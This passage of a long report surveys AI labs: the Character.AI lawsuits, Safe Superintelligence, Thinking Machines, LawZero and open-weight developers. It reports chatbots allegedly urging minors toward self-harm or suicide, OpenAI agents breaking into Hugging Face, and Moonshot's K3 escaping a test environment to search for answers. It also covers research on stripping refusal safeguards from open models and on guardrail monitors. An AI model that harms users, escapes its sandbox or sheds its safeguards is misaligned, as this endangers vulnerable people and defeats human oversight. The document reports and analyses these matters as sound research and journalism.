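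His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the defendants had designed the chatbots to pass for real people, let the chatbots have sexual conversations with a child, and built nothing to interrupt a chat or alert anyone when he talked about suicide. The company replied that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, because users have a right to receive speech whatever its source. It pointed out that courts had rejected earlier lawsuits blaming suicides on songs and games.

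In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims about faults in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations.

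It was an early ruling, and no higher court reviewed it because the case never reached trial. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York had also sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died three months before Sewell. Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*) and agreed to settle the other families' cases that month. The terms are private. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found that courts dismissed the settled cases in October, and that no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

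Kentucky sued on January 8, 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first such case from a state. In October it filed an unredacted version. According to Horwitz, this includes 2025 conversations in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or cut themselves. It isn't clear who was typing or why, and investigators sometimes provoke a chatbot to test it. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behavior after the company's later safety changes. An email that a user sent to the company's help center in March 2025 is harder to dismiss. The user reported that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill kid and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, the company had a direct warning that its chatbots were still doing this a year after Sewell's death.

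### What came before each safety change

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Hotline message for users who mention suicide, a reminder after an hour's use, and stricter limits for minors | Garcia sued the same day |
| December 2024 | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier |
| March 2025 | Weekly emails telling parents how long their child used the app and with which characters | The company had promised parental controls in December |
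| September 2025 | Removal of Disney characters | Disney had sent a legal demand |
| October 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s from late November, with new age checks | More families had sued, federal regulators had opened an inquiry, and senators had proposed a ban the day before |
| December 2026 | A plan to sell the app without the accounts of under-18s | Attorneys general had demanded protections for children in any sale |

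Lawsuits came just before most of the changes, but their effect is hard to separate from that of publicity, since a lawsuit over a child's death is widely reported. Journalists also found dangerous characters on their own, and Futurism published a series of reports on Character.AI in late 2024 (Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Several states later began investigating because of Garcia's lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

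Concern among staff is harder to trace, because little of what employees told managers is public. In October 2024 the company said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy within the previous six months. It made these hires before Garcia sued, but after Sewell had died and the app had been open for a year and a half.

Of the company's safety changes, ending open-ended chat for minors went furthest. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators, including whether such chats might harm teenagers even when the filters work perfectly. This was an important concession, because the earlier changes had mostly tried to remove bad messages from a format the company considered acceptable. The company gave up some users, but fewer than 10% had said they were under 18, and Congress was threatening to impose a ban itself. Kentucky also alleges that children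 can still get access by entering a false date of birth. In October 2026, forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits were voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them.

### The founders return to Google

Shazeer and De Freitas had left Character.AI long before then. On August 2, 2024, five months after Sewell's death and eleven weeks before his mother sued, the company announced that Google would license its technology and that both founders would return to Google with part of the research team. Google paid $2.7 billion, according to *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026). The money bought out Character.AI's investors, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars. The license was non-exclusive and Google did not buy the company, which kept the app, its users and most of its staff.

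The deal makes it less likely that the founders' main aim was to give people companions, because they left a popular app to others. They had spoken of building "personalized superintelligence", which required training ever larger models, and Character.AI's interim chief executive said after the deal that this had become too expensive for a startup. Google had the chips to do it, and had released Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in March 2023, so the founders' old complaint that it would not release a chatbot no longer applied. Wanting to build the most powerful AI explains both their departure and their return, as does wanting money.

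Shazeer went on to co-lead Gemini, Google's main AI model, and left for OpenAI in June 2026. In his announcement, quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), he called the decision difficult and gave no reason. Google was releasing chatbots by then, so excessive caution is an unlikely explanation for his second departure.

Without them, Character.AI went bankrupt with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

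On December 2 it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won an auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney, which had demanded the removal of its characters a year earlier, would pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Together, the two bids are about 2% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024, mostly for people who no longer work at Character.AI. The court still has to approve both sales, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. Kentucky's lawsuit names Shazeer and De Freitas as well as the company, so they may still have to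 defend the app's design in court.

### Was Google too cautious?

The founders' best argument is that delaying a product also does harm, because people who would have benefited go without it. Shazeer said on a podcast in 2023 that Character.AI would be very helpful to people who were lonely or depressed. A similar app, Replika, provides some evidence for this. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used it, and 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These were adults describing their own experience, and there was no comparison group, but it would be wrong to dismiss their accounts.

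Nobody has measured whether Character.AI raised or lowered the number of suicides among its 20 million users, some of whom will die by suicide whatever app they use. The evidence against it comes from individual conversations, in which chatbots failed children in ways that a better design could have prevented.

The founders were probably right that Google would have kept waiting. It had set no date for releasing Meena or LaMDA, and it launched Bard less than four months after ChatGPT, which suggests that competition influenced the decision more than safety testing did. But Google initially limited Bard to adults, then admitted teenagers in November 2023 with extra protections. Character.AI could have done the same in September 2022 without delaying access for adults.

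Shazeer told an interviewer in 2023 that the technology was ready now, "not in five years, when we solve all the problems". Some of the problems could be solved in less than five years. For example, Google's search engine had been showing a suicide hotline number since 2010, but Character.AI took two years to add one.

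## Labs founded since 2024: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and later entrants

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. SSI has since raised about $8 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reported in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* that SSI had released no model, product or research paper by November 25, 2026. Other prominent researchers have founded labs since 2024, mostly for reasons other than safety.

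### A lab with nothing to sell

Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be safe superintelligence and that it "will not do anything else up until then", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* He said he meant "safe like nuclear safety" rather than the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety.

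The plan would avoid a problem Sutskever had seen at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, said when he resigned that safety had lost out to products. A lab with no products can't divert its safety team's chips to serving customers or commit to a launch before safety tests are finished. In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence wrote that its business model would insulate safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure, so that it could "scale in peace".

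Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised to make its AI more capable as quickly as it could, provided that safety "always remains ahead", but it didn't explain how it would measure this. SSI still faces competition even without customers. If OpenAI or Anthropic seemed close to superintelligence, SSI would have to hurry or give up its only goal. It may also face commercial pressure all at once, because its first release decision would concern an extraordinarily powerful model, and by then its investors would have waited years for any income.

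### Why investors accepted the plan

Business Day (2024) reported that SSI had ten employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024, and that sources put its valuation at $5 billion. Gross said SSI wanted investors who would support spending "a couple of years" on R&D before bringing its product to market. Investors can accept that fairly easily, since many drug companies go longer without a product. But in November 2025 Sutskever estimated that an AI able to learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away.

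Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had no product, so investors were betting on its founders. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) attributed the first round to the founders' pedigree. Five months later, Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* said investors were attracted by Sutskever's reputation and his novel approach, although little was publicly known about the approach.

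Investing in SSI can make sense even if the company will probably fail. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, about 47 times as much. An investor who gave SSI a 1 in 40 chance of becoming that valuable, and assumed it would otherwise be worth nothing, would value it at $37.5 billion, though years of waiting and later share sales would reduce this figure. The first investors also saw SSI's valuation rise more than sixfold in seven months, before the company had sold anything.

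SSI's investors could also hope for a takeover. Google had bought out Character.AI's investors in a deal a month before SSI's first round, and Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025.

Investors therefore didn't need to share Sutskever's fears. One investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was a leading opponent of SB 1047, the California safety bill that Musk supported. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that Google's parent company, which builds competing models, also invested.

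Business Day reported that Sutskever chose an ordinary for-profit structure for SSI. As an OpenAI director in 2023, he had voted to remove Altman, using a power that OpenAI's unusual structure gave the nonprofit's board. He changed his mind within days. SSI's promised insulation from commercial pressure depends on its investors' patience and on private agreements with them.

### Sutskever's second thoughts

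In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he answered. He still liked staying out of the "rat race", which he said forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time, and because he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

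Patel argued that engineers made aircraft and the Linux operating system safer mostly by finding and fixing failures as they were used, and he couldn't see why AI would be different. His argument is close to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. Sutskever replied that any plan, even a straight shot, would include gradual release, and that the question was what a company should release first.

He compared his first superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn. SSI would release it to learn particular jobs, such as programming or medicine, by trial and error. This makes release more gradual but safety testing harder, because a model that keeps learning at work may pick up dangerous abilities it didn't have when the company tested it.

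Sutskever said he had come to place more importance over the past year on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He thought that even most people who work on AI can't really imagine much more powerful systems, so someone has to show those systems to them. He predicted that companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI felt powerful, and that competitors would cooperate more.

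The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Altman and Amodei both called for shared limits. Labs that release models gave these warnings, and SSI could not have given them by working in private. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so the warning came more from building powerful AI and disclosing an accident than from selling a product.

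A company with no revenue has a financial reason to decide that releasing products is good for the world. Sutskever doesn't seem to have acted on it, since SSI still had nothing on sale a year later.

### What would make SSI's AI safe?

Sutskever told Patel that SSI differs from other labs mainly in its technical approach, which he would not describe in detail. The approach concerns *generalization*, how well a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. People learn to drive in about ten hours and can handle roads they have never seen, whereas models need far more examples and fail in stranger ways. Sutskever suspects that some alignment problems are also failures of generalization. For instance, a model might learn human values from its training examples but misapply them in a situation the examples didn't cover.

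If he is right, one discovery could make AI both more capable and safer. But better generalization could also help a model pursue a bad goal more competently. SSI hasn't published an answer to this problem, so outsiders can't assess one. Its secrecy also limits how much it can improve safety, because a working method that SSI kept to itself would not make the models other labs are selling now any safer.

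Sutskever also said he would like such an AI to care about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so humans would be a tiny fraction of those it cared about. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest AI, but didn't know how. OpenAI proposed a similar cap a year later and had trouble defining it.

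### SSI at the end of 2026

Sutskever had argued that SSI's first $3 billion would go further than it seemed, because other labs use much of their computing power to serve customers and develop product features. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI spread this money over many projects, and that SSI had enough to prove its ideas.

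Eight months later, on July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after getting rare access to its research, and that SSI would increase its computing power about tenfold with Nvidia's new systems. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The companies did not disclose the sum, which eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put at $5 billion. Nvidia has seen more of SSI's work than the public has, so its investment is some evidence that the research is promising, but Nvidia also benefits when a lab commits to Nvidia's chips.

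The announcement still described SSI as having "one goal and one product". In August, amid rumors of a launch, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might soon show its work, but nothing appeared. FutureSearch now gives a 3% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, down from 38% in August, and a 40% chance that it will show the public nothing through 2028.

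SSI has given up two and a half years of possible revenue, more than most labs have sacrificed for a stated principle. But investors have covered its costs, and it may have had nothing worth selling. Releasing nothing has protected the public from any faults in its models, but it doesn't show that SSI is good at making AI safe. SSI hasn't publicly set capability thresholds or said what test results would make it stop. xAI published a framework that outsiders could criticize, even though its safety team had only two or three people.

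### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with many former colleagues, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had spent a few months at Anthropic. In its launch statement, the team argued that scientists understood frontier AI too poorly, that a few labs held most of the knowledge of how to train it, and that people found AI systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The team did not accuse OpenAI of recklessness.

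The founders promised to prevent misuse of their models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, to share their methods for building safe systems, and to help outside researchers by publishing code, data and model specifications. They planned to learn from careful testing and from monitoring models after release. These promises were sensible but included no condition for holding a model back.

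Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product. It released its first, Tinker, that October. Tinker lets customers fine-tune existing open-weight models (train them further on examples of the behavior they want) without running the chips themselves. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley were early users, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*.

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model, on July 15, 2026, and let anyone download the weights. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. The company concedes in *Inkling* (2026) that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the release as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest model than one they can customize.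 In a ranking based on blind comparisons of web apps, however, Inkling scored 1,257, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,260.

Letting users download Inkling fits well with the founders' stated reasons for leaving, but it makes one of their safety promises harder to keep. Thinking Machines can monitor what customers do on Tinker, but it can't monitor copies of Inkling on other people's computers or withdraw them the way OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Users can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. To show how easy customization was, the company had Inkling write and run its own fine-tuning job, which taught it to avoid the letter "e".

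Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that "release is irreversible". The company says it tests models thoroughly, releases them in stages, and is researching whether it can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. It plans to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" each time. How much this restrains the company depends on who judges the evidence and how much doubt they tolerate. Its business also depends on people customizing models, so it has a commercial reason to find that openness is safe.

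In June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). According to news reports in 2025, investors had agreed to give her a board vote that outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. That protects her from investors who want a rushed launch, but it also means the other directors cannot stop her from ordering one.

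### Departures from Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines has had trouble keeping its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Murati told a staff meeting that she had fired another co-founder, Barret Zoph, for poor performance and for talking to competitors, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. Two researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned over Slack during the meeting. OpenAI soon announced that it had hired all three. In all, five people left that week, and four of them went to OpenAI.

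*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes the departures as part of a cutthroat struggle for AI talent. None of the reported reasons concerns safety. People who had left OpenAI to build something more open were willing to return to a company that keeps its best models closed, which suggests that openness was less important to them than it was in the founders' statement.

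The departures put in doubt a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reports that the company was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more. That is still more than three times its 2025 valuation.

### LawZero: safety research without a product

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, started the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. One donor was Jaan Tallinn, who had also led Anthropic's first funding round.

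Bengio thinks the greatest danger comes from AI agents, which pursue goals and may resist people who get in the way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers were. Several theories usually fit the same data, so the system would keep all of them and weight each by its probability.

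LawZero wants to use such a system as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by combining its theories:

P(harm) = sum over all theories of P(theory) × P(harm if that theory is true)

Suppose an agent is about to delete some files. Under one theory, which has a 90% probability, this is routine tidying with a 0.1% chance of harm. Under the other, which has a 10% probability, the agent is hiding evidence and the chance of harm is 30%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion if the limit is 1%. A system that used only the more likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

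The hard part is getting the probabilities right. No computer can consider every possible theory, so LawZero has to train a neural network to approximate the calculation, and the network can be wrong. A Scientist AI could also become dangerous if used carelessly. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out the answers.

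LawZero has no shares to attract researchers with, and it avoids building the agents that customers most want to buy. Its initial $30 million would have covered about seven hours of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic is right that some safety methods work only on frontier models, LawZero will eventually need a partner that has one. It will also need AI companies to adopt its guardrail, or governments to require one.

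LawZero is the clearest case here of a founder putting safety first. As a prominent researcher, Bengio could very probably have raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a company, but he chose to found a nonprofit, which can't make him rich.

### The other founders' reasons

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for computing with Bengio but disagrees with him about the danger of AI. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, after years of arguing that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because predicting text doesn't teach them how the physical world works. His company, AMI Labs, builds *world models*, which learn from video and other data to predict what will happen next in general terms, without predicting every pixel. An AI could use such a model to predict the results of several actions and reject any that would break a safety rule. LeCun thinks this design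 would be easier to control, but he has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and he disagrees with other labs mainly about how to build AI.

Other founders want to speed up science. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work when the company was withholding Meena and LaMDA from release, wants Discovery Loop to do this. The founders of Periodic Labs, who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the same aim and are building automated laboratories to test ideas generated by their models. These founders can argue, as Shazeer did about chatbots, that delay also does harm, and the argument is stronger for a new medicine than for a companion app.

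Mirendil aims to automate AI research itself. The legal limits that Amodei wants on self-improving AI would restrict its main activity.

Trillium Labs and Reflection AI give openness as their reason for existing. Reflection presents itself as an American answer to the Chinese labs that publish their models' weights.

| Lab | Main reason its founders gave | Funding | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
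| SSI | Safe superintelligence without commercial pressure | $3 billion by November 2025, then about $5 billion | Sutskever gave the first sum, and news outlets reported the second |
| Thinking Machines | AI that people can understand and customize | $2 billion in July 2025 | Company announcement |
| LawZero | Safe AI that doesn't act on its own | About $30 million at launch | News reports at launch |
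| AMI Labs | A better method than language models | $1.03 billion in March 2026 | Company announcement |
| Periodic Labs | Faster science | $300 million in September 2025 | Company announcement |
| Reflection AI | Open American models | $2 billion in October 2025 | Company announcement |

Only two of these nine labs, SSI and LawZero, made safety their main reason for existing, and SSI has raised more than 250 times as much as LawZero had at launch. Nine prominent labs are not a representative sample, but they suggest that founding stories like OpenAI's and Anthropic's are no longer typical.

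As a nonprofit, LawZero has at least a legal duty to pursue its mission. SSI has accepted no comparable public obligation. Thinking Machines has published its principles for releasing weights, but it applies them itself.

### Did easy money start the wave?

A simpler explanation for all these companies is that investors made it very attractive to leave a big lab. A founder who keeps 10% of a startup that investors value at $5 billion has a stake worth $500 million on paper before the company has made anything. Few employers can match that, and the founder also gets to run the company.

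Money explains the founding of the later companies better than it explains SSI. Business Day reported that when Sutskever raised his first $1 billion, interest in funding such labs was generally waning and several founders had recently left their startups for technology giants. Founders in 2025 and 2026 had already seen the valuations of SSI and Thinking Machines. Money is also a better explanation of when people left than of what they chose to build. A researcher who only wanted a high valuation had little reason to promise investors that there would be no products, or to bet against language models while competitors were getting rich from them.

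Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025, while the company was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever told Patel that he refused, but that his co-founder Gross "in some sense said yes" and joined Meta, which brought Gross a lot of money he could use right away. This is Sutskever's account of a colleague who left him. In Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), he had written only that Gross's time at the company "has been winding down". Sutskever's refusal is good evidence that quick money wasn't his main aim, but weaker evidence that safety was, because selling to Meta would also have meant losing control of the company.

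## Open-weight developers: Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta

SSI has released nothing, while some labs let anyone download their models' weights. Mistral in Paris and two Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, became known for this. So did Meta, with its Llama models, before it switched to closed models in 2026 and then partly returned to open ones. These labs' leaders tend to worry more about a few companies owning AI than about AI escaping human control. Worry about concentrated ownership also led OpenAI to promise openness in 2015 and Trillium Labs to adopt it more recently.

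### Why companies give models away

Publishing a model's weights gives other people more control over it. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't read the patients' records, raise the price or withdraw the service. Researchers can examine the weights and retrain the model to see what changes. They usually can't see how the developer made it, because most labs keep their training data private even when they call a model "open source".

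Publishing is also good business, especially for a lab that is behind. Free models attract programmers, who build products around them and report faults. They also put pressure on competitors' prices. When many companies can host the same model, they undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running it. A lab that also has to recover billions of dollars in research costs then can't charge much more unless its own model is clearly better. OpenAI has a lot to lose if open-weight models dominate. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that their dominance could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American.

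Moonshot had another practical reason to release its weights. Three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power. With the weights public, companies with spare chips could serve the people Moonshot had to turn away.

### Why guardrails come off

Once people download a model, the only safeguard left is its tendency to refuse, which they can train away. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed this tendency from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A year later, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open models depended mainly on a single pattern in their internal activity. Erasing that pattern stopped most refusals without retraining.

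Removing a restriction can also be good. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about them and published the retrained model.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore makes two decisions that users can't easily reverse: what to leave out of training, and whether to publish at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a small model's training data. The model did about as well on other subjects as an unfiltered one, and it still did poorly on questions about such threats after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. But it could use dangerous information included in the prompt. Hacking is probably harder to filter out,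 because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

### Mistral and European independence

Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind in 2023 to found Mistral with two researchers from Meta, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. In a memo to investors that leaked that June, they called it a serious geopolitical issue that all the major developers were American. They planned to publish strong models and sell access to more specialized ones. Mensch told The New York Times in 2024 that AI models shape people's understanding of the world, and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. In the same interview he dismissed talk of AGI as a kind of religion, so he wasn't building AI out of fear of what others might build.

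Mistral released its first model in September 2023 as a bare download link, and wrote that the version tuned for chat had no moderation mechanism. That autumn, Mensch argued that the European Union's AI Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves. In February 2024 the company withheld the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This disappointed some European politicians who had defended Mistral as an independent, open alternative. The company published the weights of a later flagship, Mistral Large 3, in December 2025. Mistral has been fairly consistent about Europe, but has treated openness as one of several ways of doing business.

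### DeepSeek and research for its own sake

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his investment fund. In an interview with 暗涌Waves that May, translated as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said the new company's models had no direct connection with finance. He also hoped that even small apps could use large models cheaply, so that a few companies wouldn't monopolize the technology.

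Liang has been unusually frank about what he gets from openness. The University of Technology Sydney article *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* quotes him as saying that the company loses nothing by publishing, that "being followed is a real sense of achievement" for technical people, and that any advantage from secrecy will be short-lived. He expects DeepSeek's lasting advantage to come from its staff and what they learn. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates his July 2024 interview, describes openness as DeepSeek's dominant strategy. In Liang's account, believing in openness and using it as a strategy are almost the same thing, because good researchers like to publish and so want to work at a company that lets them.

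The best evidence of Liang Wenfeng's sincerity was his policy of no outside financing, no stock market listing and no commercialization. In 2026 he dropped the ban on financing and raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) from Tencent, the battery maker CATL, himself and others, according to *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), a blog post that cites Tencent's news service. *Despite China's 996 culture* (Royle, 2026) describes DeepSeek as a $60 billion company. DeepSeek still publishes its models, but its new investors may one day question that practice.

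Liang's reasons concern research and China's place in it rather than safety. R1 refused none of the 50 harmful prompts that Cisco, an American technology company, tried on it in January 2025. Stronger refusals would have stopped people who just use the app, though a determined expert could have removed them.

### Moonshot's change of mind

Yang Zhilin, a researcher trained at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot in 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin to build AGI. He was initially skeptical of openness. He told Tencent News in early 2024 that it would probably make no sense for a company with a leading model to publish it, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so. Moonshot kept its models closed at the time.

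After DeepSeek's R1 overtook it, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025, much as Yang had predicted a company in its position would. Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, wrote in a blog post that publishing the weights won the company attention a closed model would not have received, and that outside programmers improved the software around the model within days. He also thought it forced Moonshot to build better models, because outsiders who can run a model themselves soon notice if its results depend on hidden tricks.

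### The hacking data left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On October 23, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training in the later stages. The model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up that training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in two of the later stages. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

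Moonshot then measured the effect. Its test gives a model the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, with a hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, the model has to get its own code running on the target within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
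| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Few labs publish a comparison like this, which shows how a guardrail affected a model's ability. The effect was modest. The extra training would have raised the score 57 points above K3's, and removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model fails 19% of the time, twice as often as the version with nothing removed. But all four scores exactly match results from a 21-task test, with 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks solved. If the test had 21 tasks, the released model solved only two fewer than the other version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

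The scores also describe the model as Moonshot released it. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so attackers can now train the model on the kind of material Moonshot took out. They can also make more than three attempts. Moonshot made its cuts late in training, after the model had already learned a great deal about software, so *Deep Ignorance* gives little reason to think this gap will last.

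Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It didn't claim to have made the model harmless. According to Maier, the company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But closed models come with filters and monitoring, so for an attacker who wants to avoid both, the relevant comparison is with the best model available for download. On Moonshot's own test, that was DeepSeek's, which would mean K3.1 Pro added little. However, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 64% on its index of hacking ability, compared with 57% for a version of DeepSeek's model and 41% for K3, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

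The most worrying result comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 in June, so Moonshot kept its promise about the absolute frontier, but no open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model in April to give defenders time, and they got about seven months.

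The data cut was a small sacrifice for Moonshot, which gave up a little ability that security teams would have paid for but kept a model that matched or approached the best closed ones at coding. Moonshot also had other reasons to look responsible. K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look for answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools about a week before the launch, which was probably too late to have prompted the cuts unless Moonshot knew the controls were coming. Moonshot would have sacrificed much more by removing more material until the score fell close to K3's, or by keeping the weights private and selling only access. It deserves credit for publishing figures that let outsiders see how small the reduction was.

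### Meta closes its models and reopens some

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. In the same essay he gave a commercial reason, which was that Meta didn't sell access to AI models and so lost no revenue by giving Llama away. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's for its phone apps.

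A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to the text in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025). By then Llama 4 had disappointed many developers and Meta was spending heavily on a new team. Jewish World Review reports that Meta began to prioritize models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Zuckerberg's 2024 reason for saying that openness cost Meta nothing no longer applied.

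Meta has since published some of its new Muse models and kept others closed:

| Date | Model | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a laptop | Yes |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | No |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes |

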